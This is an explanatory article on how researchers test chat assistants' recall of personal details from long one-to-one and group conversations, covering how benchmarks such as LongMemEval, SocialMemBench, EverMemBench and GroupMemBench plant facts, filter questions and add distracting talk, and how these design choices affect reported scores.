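# Testing whether chat assistants remember personal details from long group conversations

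## What an assistant's memory is and how a recall test works

Conversational memory is a chat assistant's ability to use, in a later conversation, something that people said in an earlier one. Researchers measure it with recall benchmarks. They place a detail about a person in a long record of conversation, called the history, have the assistant process the history, and then ask about the detail. Most early benchmarks used conversations between two people or between one user and an assistant. Since early 2026, researchers have also built benchmarks around group chats, where the assistant has to keep track of who said what about whom.

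A chat assistant needs a memory because the language model it runs on keeps nothing from one request to the next. OpenAI's developer guide describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". An assistant can follow a conversation only because the application resends the earlier messages with each new one. A new conversation starts with no earlier messages, so anything the assistant should still know about the user has to come from outside the model.

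### A dinner for four

In an invented example, Marta, Jonas, Leila and Owen share a group chat with an assistant. On 3 March Marta proposes dinner at a Thai restaurant on Saturday the 14th. Jonas replies the same day that they should warn the kitchen, because Leila is allergic to peanuts. On 4 March Leila asks whether anyone knows a babysitter for her son, and adds that he can't have milk. On 5 March Owen writes that he works that Saturday and has moved the booking to Sunday the 15th, and Marta answers that Sunday suits her. On 9 March Jonas posts a long complaint about a football match. On 12 March Owen asks the assistant what the restaurant needs to know and which day the booking is for.

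The right answer is that Leila has a peanut allergy and the table is for Sunday. The assistant can give this answer reliably only if it has kept each fact along with its subject, speaker and date.

| Fact | Subject | Speaker | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic to peanuts | Leila | Jonas | 3 March |
| Cannot have milk | Leila's son | Leila | 4 March |
| Dinner is on Saturday 14 March | The group | Marta | 3 March |
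| Dinner is on Sunday 15 March | The group | Owen | 5 March |

Leila never mentions her own allergy, so a search of her messages finds only her mention of milk, which concerns somebody who isn't coming. Jonas reports her peanut allergy, and software that files each statement under the person who made it will record the allergy as his. *SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026) traced this error in several existing memory systems. Without the dates, the software can't choose between Saturday and Sunday. It also needs to record who reported the allergy, so that when Leila says Jonas got it wrong, it can tell that she is correcting his statement and not her own.

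*SpeakerMem-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system whose records have separate fields for the source of a statement and its "owner", the person it concerns. In the paper's example, "Alice believes that Bob has agreed", Alice is the source and Bob is the owner.

### Three ways to supply the past

The simplest method, called full context, is to give the model the entire history with every question. For Owen's question, the model would read all six messages, including the talk about football, so no information would be lost before it reached the model. The drawbacks are that a model can accept only so much text at once (its context window, measured in word fragments called tokens), that someone pays to process the whole history with every question, and that models tend to use information less well as the input grows.

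Retrieval searches the history without changing it. Software splits the history into messages or pairs of messages, indexes them, and passes only the best matches to the answer model, the language model that writes the reply. BM25, a standard keyword method, ranks texts by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval compares numerical representations of meaning, so a question about what the restaurant needs to know may match a message about peanuts even if they share almost no words.

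A memory system does more processing in advance. As messages come in, a language model turns them into extracted facts, summaries or a graph of linked entries, and the system later searches those notes. Mem0, a widely tested example, extracts single facts, then adds, updates or deletes entries as the conversation continues. A good note on the dinner chat might read "Leila: peanut allergy, according to Jonas, 3 March". Such notes are compact, but any details they leave out are lost unless the system also keeps the original messages, as SpeakerMem-R1 does.

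*Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes retrieval and memory systems in one notation, slightly simplified here. Let H be the history and q the question. A construction step C produces a searchable store, M = C(H). A retrieval step P selects items from it, U = P(q, M). The answer model G then writes the answer, G(q, U). C only builds an index when a system searches the raw history, but in a memory system it uses a language model to rewrite the conversation. Full context skips both steps, so the answer is G(q, H).

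Which method recalls most depends heavily on the answer model. Zhou and colleagues compared all three on 500 questions from *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), each with a history of about 115,000 tokens. The best search of the raw history gave 78.0% correct answers, the best of six memory systems 64.0%, and full context 22.2%. The full-context score needs some care because the answer model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model, and the experimenters cut each history to its latest 100,000 tokens. The cut removed perhaps an eighth of a typical history, which can't explain most of the loss, so the more likely cause is that the model handles long input badly.

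The ranking changes with stronger models. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) found that on LongMemEval and an older benchmark, LoCoMo, GPT-5-mini recalled more facts from the full history than a system built on Mem0 did. In tests by Zheng and colleagues on Owolabi's group chats, GPT-5.6-luna answered 71.3% of questions correctly with the full history and 64.4% with SpeakerMem-R1, the best of the alternatives they tried. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the two methods came out level. Zheng and colleagues ran no full-context test on two larger group benchmarks because it wasn't feasible.

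However, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit estimate that a memory system becomes cheaper than rereading a 100,000-token history after about ten turns of conversation, and sooner for longer histories. But Zhou and colleagues found that building the notes could take hours for a single conversation.

### The test, step by step

Wu and colleagues define each test item as four parts, (S, q, t_q, a). S is the history, a list of dated sessions [(t_1, S_1), …, (t_N, S_N)] from earliest to latest, where a session is one sitting of conversation. The question is q, its date is t_q, and the right answer is a. The question always comes after the last session, so t_q > t_N. If each day of the dinner chat counts as a session, there are four sessions, t_4 is 9 March, t_q is 12 March, and a is "Leila, peanuts, Sunday 15 March".

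The test's makers first plant a fact in one or more sessions, often as a passing remark, so they know the right answer and which messages contain it. These messages are called the evidence.

The next step is ingestion, in which the system receives the history in order, without the question, and builds its memory as it goes. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an update after every message. Memory starts empty, as M_0, and then M_i = f(M_{i−1}, m_i), where m_i is the i-th message with its author, time and text. Owolabi has the system update after each session instead. EverMemBench, a benchmark of simulated office chats introduced in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), delivers one day's messages at a time from all the groups in a project, over a simulated year. Whatever the step size, a memory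 system has to choose what to keep before it receives any questions. On 3 March, for example, nothing indicates that Jonas's remark about peanuts will be more useful than the name of the restaurant.

Other conversation surrounds the evidence and continues until the question is asked. Wu and colleagues add unrelated sessions until the history reaches the desired length, about 115,000 tokens in their smaller version and 1.5 million, spread over 500 sessions, in the larger. Any material that doesn't answer the question is a distractor. The football complaint is easy to ignore. Leila's line about milk is harder because it also concerns food that somebody in her family can't have.

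The system then receives a question. In the strict form of the test, which Owolabi uses, it answers from its stored memory alone, without seeing the conversation again. In a group conversation, the right answer may also depend on who is asking.

The right answer to a recall question depends on when the question is asked. In *One Assistant, Many Memories*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, GroupAssistBench, from real Chinese group chats that included a working assistant. They give each question a cutoff, and the system may use only the messages before it. In one trip-planning group, the members first agreed to leave on 1 May and later moved the departure to 30 April. The right answer to a question at message 104 includes 1 May, but a reply to a request at message 452 loses points if it uses that date.

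In the last step, a language model usually grades the reply by comparing it with the reference answer *a*, which may be a short phrase or, for open-ended questions, a description of what a good reply contains.

A wrong answer at this point could come from any of the earlier steps, so researchers repeat the questions under easier conditions. In the oracle condition, they give the model only the evidence. When Wu and colleagues did this in 2024, GPT-4o answered 87.0% of the questions correctly with the evidence alone and 60.6% with the whole 115,000-token history. The questions were the same, so the difference of about 26 points is due to the surrounding conversation. GPT-4o missed the other 13% even when it was given only the evidence.

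All this differs from writing entries directly into an assistant's store, as Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) did in *PersistBench*. They gave the model between 4 and 16 ready-made statements about a user in its standing instructions, then a query, because deployed assistants appear to insert stored notes in much the same way. This format suits their purpose, which was to test whether models bring up remembered details where they don't belong, but it can't show whether a system would have picked the detail out of a conversation. For the dinner chat, the experimenter would type in "Leila is allergic to peanuts", and the test would skip the hard part, which is getting from Jonas's remark to that sentence with the right name on it.

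### From needles to group chats

The needle-in-a-haystack test of 2023 popularized the method of hiding a fact in a long text and asking a model to find it. Greg Kamradt inserted a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park into a collection of essays by the investor Paul Graham, as The Decoder's *GPT-4 Turbo's best new feature doesn't work very well* recounts. He then asked GPT-4 to find it. His slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show the results for 15 positions in the text and 15 lengths from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. In long documents, GPT-4 began to miss the sentence when it was between 10% and 50% of the way down. Newer models find such a sentence almost every time. It is easy to find because it has nothing to do with the surrounding text, nothing later contradicts it, and it isn't tied to any particular person.

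A separate line of work produced data on long-running chats. ParlAI's *Beyond Goldfish Memory* (2022) collected conversations in which pairs of people chatted over as many as five sessions and came back to what they had learnt about each other. The researchers judged how well models continued these chats but didn't quiz the models on particular facts.

Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) added the quiz in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*. In their benchmark, LoCoMo, language models play two people with invented lives, and human annotators correct the conversations. The paper's February 2024 version reports an average of about 300 turns and 9,000 tokens per conversation, over up to 35 sessions. The version published that August reports 600 turns, 16,000 tokens and up to 32 sessions, so descriptions of LoCoMo don't always agree.

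*DialSim* (2024) introduced group conversations to these tests. The model plays the main character of *Friends*, *The Big Bang Theory* or *The Office*. As the script runs, other characters ask it questions without warning, and it has a few seconds to answer. Because the scripts are famous, a model may be able to answer from plot details it learned in training rather than from the conversation.

Later in 2024, LongMemEval returned to conversations between one user and one assistant. Wu and colleagues objected that the conversations in earlier benchmarks were short and mostly between humans, and that no benchmark included questions about facts that had changed or things the assistant had said.

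In 2026 several teams focused on group conversations. Hu and colleagues argued that irrelevant filler mainly tests tolerance of noise, so in EverMemBench they made projects and decisions overlap across office chats. Yang and colleagues tied each question to a particular asker. Owolabi replaced office chats with conversations among friends, families and clubs, where no job titles help tell people apart. All three generated their conversations with language models, whereas GroupAssistBench uses real chats. *Beyond Dyadic Memory* (2026) extends the test to spoken conversation, where a system must also recognise who is talking.

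| Benchmark | Date | Who talks | Length of history | Built by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 2024 | Two invented people | About 9,000 tokens (first version) | Maharana and colleagues |
| LongMemEval | 2024 | One user and an assistant | 115,000 or 1.5 million tokens | Wu and colleagues |
| EverMemBench | February 2026 | Office staff in several groups | About 1 million tokens per project | Hu and colleagues |
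| GroupMemBench | May 2026 | Work groups in four industries | 2.7 million tokens on average | Yang and colleagues |
| SocialMemBench | May 2026 | Social groups of 4 to 30 | About 6,800 tokens per group | Owolabi |
| GroupAssistBench | November 2026 | Real groups with an assistant | About 1,600 messages per group | Hu and colleagues |

Conversation length is a poor guide to difficulty. Owolabi's histories are shorter than LoCoMo's, and any current model can read one in full. But GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, averaged only 0.370 out of 1 when given the full conversation. In later runs by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.6-luna scored much higher, at 0.769, but it still lost almost a quarter of the marks on conversations about as long as a magazine article.

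## How a fact is planted and how the question is checked

A recall question tests memory only if its answer depends on the conversation history. If a model can guess the answer from common sense, a right answer is no evidence of memory. If the fact also appears somewhere the benchmark makers didn't intend, a system can lose the planted message and still answer correctly. If the evidence doesn't support the reference answer, even a system with perfect memory is marked wrong. Benchmark makers guard against these faults both when they plant the facts and when they check the finished questions.

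### From an attribute to a question

Wu and colleagues began LongMemEval with a list of 164 attributes that people commonly mention about themselves to an assistant. The list has five categories: demographic information, lifestyle, situational context, life events and belongings. Lifestyle is by far the longest, with entries as specific as coupons, bedtimes, packing habits and aquarium keeping.

For each attribute, Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, wrote a long paragraph of invented personal facts covering days, weeks or months. The researchers drew a paragraph at random and had the model propose questions and answers. For question types that need more reasoning, they also took proposals from GPT-4o. The models produced about 1,000 questions of each type, but most were poor. Human experts filtered and rewrote them to the difficulty they wanted, which left about 5%. The finished benchmark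 has 500 questions of seven types, which test five abilities.

| Question type | Ability | What a right answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Single-session, user | Information extraction | A detail the user mentioned in one session |
| Single-session, assistant | Information extraction | A detail the assistant mentioned in one session |
| Single-session, preference | Information extraction | A reply that makes use of what the user has revealed |
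| Multi-session | Multi-session reasoning | Details combined or compared across two or more sessions |
| Knowledge update | Knowledge updates | The latest value of a detail that changed |
| Temporal reasoning | Temporal reasoning | Session dates and the times the user mentions |
| Abstention | Abstention | Noticing that the user never supplied the information |

The researchers made the 30 abstention questions by altering questions of the other types so that each rests on a false premise. In the dinner chat, an example would be "What is Owen allergic to?" The right reply is that nobody has mentioned Owen having an allergy.

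The experts then split each answer into evidence statements, one for each fact the answer depends on. In an invented example, the answer to "How much have I spent on the new dog?" splits into a $90 vet bill and a $35 leash. Each statement goes into its own session, so a system that finds only the vet bill will give the wrong total. Most questions need evidence from more than one session, and some need six.

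Wu and colleagues wrote each session by having Llama 3 play both sides of a conversation of at most ten rounds. When playing the user, the model saw the background paragraph and one evidence statement. It was told to ask the assistant for help with something and convey the fact along the way, in messages of one or two plain sentences, without touching on the question's other evidence. For the statement "I bought a new car last month", the simulated user might ask about car insurance and mention the purchase in passing. Conveying the fact indirectly makes the test harder for a memory system that takes notes, because the session is mainly about insurance.

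Annotators read every session and edited about 70% of them. They checked that each session contained the intended evidence and no other, and that speakers referred to dates as people do in conversation, since models tend to be too formal about this. They also tried to vary where the evidence appeared within sessions, but most of it still ended up near the beginning, so a system could gain some advantage just by focusing on the start of each session.

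### Planting facts in a group

LongMemEval's planted facts all belong to one user's history. In a group, benchmark makers must also record who each fact is about and who revealed it, and Owolabi built SocialMemBench around that record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the group first, then its conversations, and finally the questions.

The rules for the first stage ensure that there is material for later questions. Every member must have a preference that changes. Every group needs at least one tense or mixed relationship and at least one norm that some member doesn't share, so that there can be a question about whether the norm applies to everybody. No two members may have the same combination of formality, emoji use and humour, because some questions depend on telling two people apart by how they write.

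In the second stage, Claude planned each session's date, topic, active members and two to four facts to plant, then wrote the session as a WhatsApp-style thread. For every planted fact, the dataset stores the subject, the speaker, the session and turn, and the exact words that reveal it. The 7,355 messages contain 1,091 planted facts, or about one for every seven messages. With so little filler, the difficulty has to come mainly from how people reveal the facts.

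Each fact has an implicitness level from 1 to 3. At level 1, someone states the fact directly. At level 2, a reader has to infer it from a complaint, a reaction or a passing comment. At level 3, the reader has to infer it from silence, deflection or a change of subject. Levels 2 and 3 account for 89% of the planted facts. In one type of case, the group settles on a plan and one member goes quiet, and the question is about what that member really thought. In another, two people say similar things about related topics, and the system has to work out which of them held the view in question.

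Owolabi traces one fact about Priya, a hospital pharmacist in an invented group of 22 close friends, through all three stages. In the first stage, Claude gave Priya a change of habit. She used to run half-marathons and post training plans to the chat, but took up volleyball after a stress fracture.

Priya reveals the change in the third session, which is about health and exercise. Priya invites the others to watch the volleyball league finals on Saturday. Devon remembers the training plans and asks whether Priya used to run half-marathons. "i did. moved on," Priya replies. Aanya jokes that there is a story behind this that Devon won't hear in the chat. Priya tells it anyway: "stress fracture during residency. team sport now. easier on the body." The dataset stores that message as the evidence, with Priya as both subject and speaker.

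In the third stage, Claude turned the fact into a question about what indicates that Priya's relationship to running and team sport has changed, and what caused the change. A complete answer includes the old habit, the injury and the new sport.

The example gives some reason to treat the 89% as a rough figure. The fact is level 3, the level for silence and deflection, which suits "moved on", but the message stored as evidence states the reason outright. The question also shares the words "team sport" with that message, so a keyword search would probably find it. Devon's message, where the old habit comes up, would be harder to find that way.

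### A year of office work

For EverMemBench, Hu and colleagues planned a year of work at an invented company and generated the conversations from the plan. The company has 170 employees and five projects, each with three sub-projects, and each sub-project has its own group chat. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the work into 2,120 tasks and gave each one an owner, a deadline and a place in the sequence. Automatic checks ensured that no task depended on a later one. This plan, which Hu and colleagues call the blueprint, fixes the facts before any conversation is generated.

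The same model wrote the chats one working day at a time, over 365 simulated days. For each day it received the tasks starting, continuing or ending, and summaries of the previous week and month to keep it from contradicting what people had already said. The owner of a task had to take part in discussing it. Nobody was allowed to declare a task finished before its deadline, since otherwise a question about how long the task took could have several defensible answers. A separate check distinguished promises like "I will finish this today" from real announcements of completion.

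Many of the questions come directly from this structure. A language model searched the blueprint and chats for usable facts, such as who owned a task and what that person did next. When the story had no suitable chain of evidence, Hu and colleagues planted one by adding messages that looked like meeting notes or data dictionary entries from real project members.

An invented example shows roughly how the implanted cases work. Everybody in the company knows that laptop purchases go to the finance team. A meeting note from April mentions that equipment for the Oslo office falls under code K7. An entry from June, in another thread, names Irina as the person who handles K7. The question is who should approve a laptop for Oslo. A search for laptop purchases brings up the finance rule, which looks like a complete answer but is wrong. Irina's entry mentions neither laptops nor Oslo, so a system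 can reach it only through the April note. The finance rule is a decoy. EverMemBench usually takes its decoy from a general procedure already in the chats instead of implanting one.

The questions must not give away the answer. Hu and colleagues also replaced technical terms in some questions with descriptions of what each thing does, so that an assistant couldn't find the evidence just by matching words.

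### Does the question need the history?

Hu and colleagues ran a blind test to remove questions that a model could answer from general knowledge. They showed the questions and answer options, without the conversation, to four models: GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They discarded any question that a majority of the models answered correctly with high confidence.

They later gave the finished set to GPT-4.1-mini, again with no history. On the multiple-choice questions about the company's rules and how they changed, the model got between 7.8% and 11.7% right, far below the 25% expected from random guessing. Hu and colleagues reasonably take low scores like these as confirmation that the questions require memory. But scores this far below chance also suggest that the wrong options mislead models. The researchers deliberately wrote some options to agree with common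 sense but break a rule in the chats. A system that remembers nothing would therefore score below 25% on these questions, so 25% is the wrong baseline for judging how much a low-scoring system has remembered.

### Is the evidence enough?

Hu and colleagues next tested whether the evidence was sufficient to answer each question. They split each project's conversation into segments at the boundaries between tasks, and gave a model the question with only the segment that contains the evidence. They rejected a question unless the model answered it correctly and cited the messages that support the answer.

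Passing this test doesn't guarantee that the answer is clear. When the researchers later gave models the evidence for questions about how long something took, the best model answered only 60.0% correctly. Hu and colleagues explain that the evidence contains confusing signals, including premature announcements that a task is complete, which their own rules for writing the chats were supposed to exclude. Some of these questions probably have less clear answers than the reference answers suggest, although models also make mistakes when calculating the dates.

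LongMemEval's oracle condition provides a similar check. GPT-4o answered 92.4% of the questions correctly in that condition when told to take notes before answering. So a 2024 model could work out the answers to at least nine in ten questions from the planted material. The rest could be faulty or just hard.

Owolabi used a "blind critic", which is given the whole conversation but not the notes on which facts are planted where. The critic answers every question, and its answers are scored against the reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Owolabi admitted a group to the benchmark only if the critic's average score was at least 0.70. In the published set, the overall average was 0.952 and no group fell below 0.86.

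The critic was Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model that wrote the conversations and the questions. Owolabi acknowledges the overlap and relies on human review and tests with other companies' models to limit its effect. But on the small groups, where the critic averaged 0.99, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.719 with the same text. GPT-5.6-luna, though newer than the critic, also scored well below it in Zheng and colleagues' runs on the full set. Part of the difference may come from the prompts and the grading. But a model may also pick up its own hints more easily, in which case 0.952 overstates how recoverable the answers are for anyone else.

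### Is the answer anywhere else?

Even when the evidence is enough to answer the question, other parts of the history may also reveal the answer or contradict it. Wu and colleagues tried to prevent conflicts by choosing unrelated sessions about other attributes and mixing them with sessions from public chat collections. Some conflicts apparently remained. According to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, they cleaned the history sessions further in September 2025 "to prevent interference on answer correctness". The 2024 results, including GPT-4o's, predate this cleaning and aren't strictly comparable with later ones.

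To test for this, Hu and colleagues gave a model the question with each of the other segments in turn and made it choose one of the four options. If it chose wrongly, they cleared the segment. If it chose correctly, they asked again, this time allowing "cannot determine" and requiring detailed reasoning. If the model was correct again, they sent the question to a human reviewer.

The second attempt is necessary because a model can guess the right answer by luck. A project has about 424 tasks, so if there is one segment per task, each question goes through more than 400 of these trials. A model guessing evenly among four options would be right in about 100 of them. Because the model sees only one segment at a time, the test can't detect an answer that somebody could piece together from two unintended segments. This limitation matters most for EverMemBench's hardest questions, which depend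 on combining messages from different places.

People made the final decisions on all three benchmarks, but they checked some more thoroughly than others. Human experts filtered or rewrote all of LongMemEval's questions. A human reviewer checked every SocialMemBench question and answer for plausibility, correct attribution and completeness. Hu and colleagues had 2,400 questions, so they concentrated on those that the automatic tests had flagged and spot-checked the rest.

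### Keeping only the questions that a search system fails

The checks described so far mostly remove questions that are broken or that don't need the history. For GroupMemBench, Yang and colleagues also removed questions that were too easy, using a working retrieval system to identify them.

Each question starts from an anchor, a message from the group conversation that contains the intended answer. One language model confirms that the message can support a concrete answer, and another drafts a question about it for a particular member of the group to ask. The question then enters a "solve-judge-refine loop", in which a baseline system searches the conversation and attempts an answer, and a model judge grades the attempt. If the answer is right, the question is rewritten to be harder and the baseline tries again. As soon as the baseline gets it wrong, the question is added to the benchmark.

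This is an easy way to get hard questions without having people write them. It also changes what a score means. If S is the system under test and B is the baseline, the benchmark measures P(S right | B wrong), the chance that S correctly answers a question that B failed, rather than P(S right), the chance that S correctly answers a typical question.

Suppose the baseline correctly answers 60 of 100 draft questions and, to keep the example simple, the makers discard those 60 instead of rewriting them. That leaves 40 questions in the benchmark. The table adds two invented systems that also answer 60 of the original 100 correctly. One works much like the baseline and tends to fail on the same questions, while the other works differently and its failures are unrelated to the baseline's.

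| System | Right among the 60 discarded | Right among the 40 kept | Score on all 100 | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 0 | 60% | 0% |
| Similar system | 56 | 4 | 60% | 10% |
| Different system | 36 | 24 | 60% | 60% |

All three systems are equally good, yet their benchmark scores run from 0% to 60%. The real effect is smaller because Yang and colleagues rewrite the easy questions instead of dropping them, so part of the added difficulty is genuine and applies to every system. Language models also vary from run to run, and a baseline that failed a question once may get it right the next time. Still, low absolute scores on GroupMemBench partly result from how the benchmark was built, so the best system's 46.0% can't be used to estimate how often an assistant would answer correctly in an ordinary work chat.

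The loop also affects the comparison between systems. BM25, the keyword search, scored 43.2% and beat four of the five memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested. They conclude that turning conversation into notes tends to destroy information that the raw messages preserve. But they describe the baseline in the loop only as a competent retrieval system and don't name its search method. If it was BM25, then BM25 reached 43.2% on questions chosen because it had failed them, and the conclusion is stronger than it looks. If it was dense retrieval, the loop put systems that search by meaning at a disadvantage, including the memory systems that rely on dense search, and some of BM25's lead could come from the selection.

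Owolabi's questions have a milder version of the same bias. The rules for writing them exclude any question that a search for a single word or name would answer, which puts keyword search at a disadvantage. The bias is milder because Owolabi applied a written standard and didn't run a particular system to see what it would miss.

Selecting questions that the baseline fails also favours bad questions. A baseline can fail because the question is hard, because it is ambiguous, or because the reference answer is wrong, and the loop doesn't distinguish between these causes. Suppose 5 of 100 drafts are faulty and the baseline always misses those, while it answers 70% of the 95 sound ones. On the first pass, the makers would accept the 5 faulty questions and about 28 sound ones, so the faulty share would rise from 5% to about 15%. Sound questions that are rewritten and accepted later can lower that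 share, but each rewrite can also introduce a mistake. The check on the anchor message keeps out some faulty questions, but it happens before the question is written, so it can't show that the final wording still leads to the answer.

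## How distractors are added and what they do to accuracy

Once a benchmark's makers have their questions and evidence, they decide how much other conversation to put around the evidence and what that conversation is about, and both choices affect the score.

### Filling out the history

Wu and colleagues build a separate LongMemEval history for each question. They draw filler sessions at random, insert the evidence sessions among them, and give every session a plausible date. Some filler sessions are simulated, such as one about bedtimes when the question is about the user's car. Others are public chats from ShareGPT and UltraChat, two collections of chatbot conversations.

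Token counts for the same history vary because models divide text into tokens differently. In *Memory Makes the Difference*, Wang, Thomas and colleagues (2026) instead counted words, finding about 776,000 per history in LongMemEval's 1.5-million-token version. At the same ratio, the 115,000-token version has roughly 60,000 words per history, about the length of a short novel. *HeadMem* (2026) reports that the cleaned release of the shorter version has about 48 sessions per question, at most six of which contain evidence.

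In *MemOps*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write each evidence conversation in three segments of eight messages, then insert the segments into different UltraChat conversations so that the user and the assistant still take turns. The evidence averages about 2,600 tokens and the finished history about 61,000, so the evidence makes up roughly 4% of the text.

Filler like this is harder to use in a group chat, because an unrelated conversation would bring in people who aren't members. In EverMemBench, most of the messages surrounding the evidence are from the same colleagues discussing their other work.

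### Unrelated, similar and misleading talk

If someone asks the assistant in the dinner chat what Leila is allergic to, Jonas's complaint about football is unrelated talk that only makes the history longer.

A second kind of distractor shares words with the evidence or the question. If Leila had joked that Owen is allergic to washing up, a search for her allergies might rank the message highly because it contains "allergic" and comes from her, even though it isn't about her own allergies.

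The most dangerous kind of distractor is about the same topic as the correct detail but gives a different answer. For example, Jonas might mention that Leila's sister is allergic to shellfish, and a model that confuses the sister with Leila will warn the restaurant about the wrong food. Outdated details, such as the original Saturday booking, are also distractors of this kind.

*MemDelta* (Wang, 2026) describes a LongMemEval question about the length of the user's daily commute. The right answer is 45 minutes each way. One dense search returned a passage from a different context that mentioned "an hour each way", and the model answered wrongly. When Wang changed only the embedding model, which turns text into numerical representations, the search found the right passage. So LongMemEval contains some misleading passages despite its makers' precautions.

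Wang, Thomas and colleagues tried to measure the harm from misleading and irrelevant memories separately. They had a language model sort the 15 memories that a search returned for each question, then compared GPT-4o's answers with and without the unhelpful ones. They looked only at questions whose score changed, so 50% improvements would mean no net effect. On LongMemEval's longer version, 42% of the changes in answer accuracy were improvements when they added misleading memories, and 46% when they added irrelevant ones, so both kinds seem to do slight harm. The figures can't show which kind does more harm per memory, because the researchers didn't control how many of each the search returned, and a question might come with one misleading memory and ten irrelevant ones.

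### Distractors written to match the evidence

*UtilMem* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) uses distractors that share vocabulary with the evidence. The benchmark has 1,717 items in five areas, including personal finance and fitness, with histories of 80,000 to 220,000 tokens.

In the first stage, a language model reads an evidence session and plans conversations that would be easy to confuse with it. Each plan has a different subject area, a purpose for the conversation, and five to ten keywords from the evidence. In an invented example, the evidence is a session about paying off a credit card, and the plan is for a history lesson on war debts that uses "debt", "interest", "balance" and "payment".

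In the second stage, the model writes several conversations from each plan. The keywords must appear naturally, but vocabulary from the new subject must dominate so that a careful reader can see at once that the conversation is about something else. The model may not copy or contradict anything in the evidence. This rule keeps the reference answer correct, but it also excludes most distractors like the shellfish example. With N plans per evidence session and M conversations per plan, each evidence session has N × M distractors. Qing and colleagues then mix in sessions from the other four areas as weaker distractors.

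The questions call for long answers, such as a plan that draws on several sessions, so answers can't be graded by checking for a short phrase. A model first writes a reference answer using only the evidence, and this answer counts as 10 out of 10. Two judge models then rate each system's answer from 1 to 10 against the reference. If R is the average rating, the reported score is 100 × (R − 1) / 9, so an answer as good as the reference scores 100.

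Simple dense search over the raw conversations scored about 59, and the memory systems scored between 17.3 (Mem0) and 56.0 (A-MEM). Even when the search had returned at least 80% of the evidence sessions, average ratings ranged from 6.4 to 7.9 out of 10, depending on the area. Some of that shortfall comes from distraction and some from the difficulty of combining several sessions.

To study distraction separately, Qing and colleagues gave three models all the evidence and added distractor sessions in shuffled order. Some runs used similar sessions and others used unrelated ones.

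| Model | 10 similar | 10 unrelated | 40 similar | 40 unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 48.2 | 66.8 | 47.4 | About 57 to 60 |
| Qwen3-235B | 59.2 | 69.6 | 56.0 | About 57 to 60 |
| Qwen3-Max | 63.1 | 71.3 | 57.2 | About 57 to 60 |

Qing and colleagues conclude that similarity matters more than length. The results support this with ten distractors, but with forty, the two larger models do almost as badly with unrelated sessions as with similar ones, differing by at most about four points. Most of the drop from similar sessions comes early, while unrelated sessions keep lowering the score as more are added.

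They estimate that about two similar sessions are enough to lower a model's score by a quarter. This probably overstates the harm, because the starting score of 100 comes from a lightly reworded copy of the reference answer, not from a fresh attempt by the model. A new long answer might well differ from the reference and lose marks even if the distractors did no harm. The comparison between similar and unrelated sessions doesn't have this problem, since both start from the same score.

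### From the evidence alone to the full history

In the 2024 LongMemEval comparison, GPT-4o's accuracy was 26 points lower with the full history than with the evidence alone. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell 41 points, from 74.4% to 33.4%. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.4% with the full history, well above the 70B model, so a model's general ability was a poor predictor of its accuracy with the full history.

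The added conversation causes these drops, but it changes several things at once. It lengthens the input, adds sessions that the model can confuse with the evidence, and may put the evidence in a less favourable position. The comparison also does not test note-taking, since the model reads the original conversation both times.

The model may also refuse to answer when given a long history. In *MemDelta*, Claude Sonnet answered 14.0% of 300 LongMemEval questions correctly with the full history and refused to answer 188 of the 300. When asked for the name of a Spotify playlist the user had created, it replied that it had no information about any playlists, although the name was in the history. It answered correctly when a search passed it only the relevant passages.

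Wang attributes this to length, because shortening the histories to about 47,000 tokens raised Sonnet's accuracy to 38.0% and reduced refusals from 63% to 41%. However, the shortened run used only 100 questions, and they seem to have been easier, since Sonnet with retrieval scored 61.0% on those 100 and 44.7% on the 300. The choice of questions therefore probably explains part of the improvement. The other models also behaved differently from Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini did about equally well with retrieval and with the full history, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did 14 points better with the full history than with retrieval.

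*MemOps* makes a similar comparison with newer models. Hao and colleagues asked 2,006 questions twice, once with the evidence conversation alone and once with its segments scattered through a 61,000-token history. They also added an average of 5.7 snippets per history that resemble the evidence but don't change the right answer.

| Model | Test | Evidence only | Full history | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
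| GPT-4o | LongMemEval | 87.0% | 60.6% | −26.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | LongMemEval | 74.4% | 33.4% | −41.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LongMemEval | 71.0% | 45.4% | −25.6 |
| GPT-4o | MemOps | 85.0% | 79.4% | −5.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | MemOps | 87.9% | 79.8% | −8.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | MemOps | 88.8% | 80.8% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | MemOps | 91.4% | 79.0% | −12.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MemOps | 91.6% | 79.0% | −12.6 |
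| Gemini 3 Flash | MemOps | 84.8% | 66.3% | −18.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MemOps | 79.0% | 79.8% | +0.8 |

GPT-4o lost 26 points on one test and fewer than 6 on the other. The MemOps histories are about half as long and the questions are different, so the size of a drop depends on the test as well as the model. Accuracy fell most on questions that require a model to put several changes in order. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy dropped from 89.0% to 72.7% on these, but hardly changed on questions about preferences that the model had to infer from several clues.

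DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly better with the longer history. Hao and colleagues suggest this is because the model judge is somewhat inconsistent, and because DeepSeek-V4-Flash tends to repeat all the old and corrected values when they appear close together, instead of giving just the current one.

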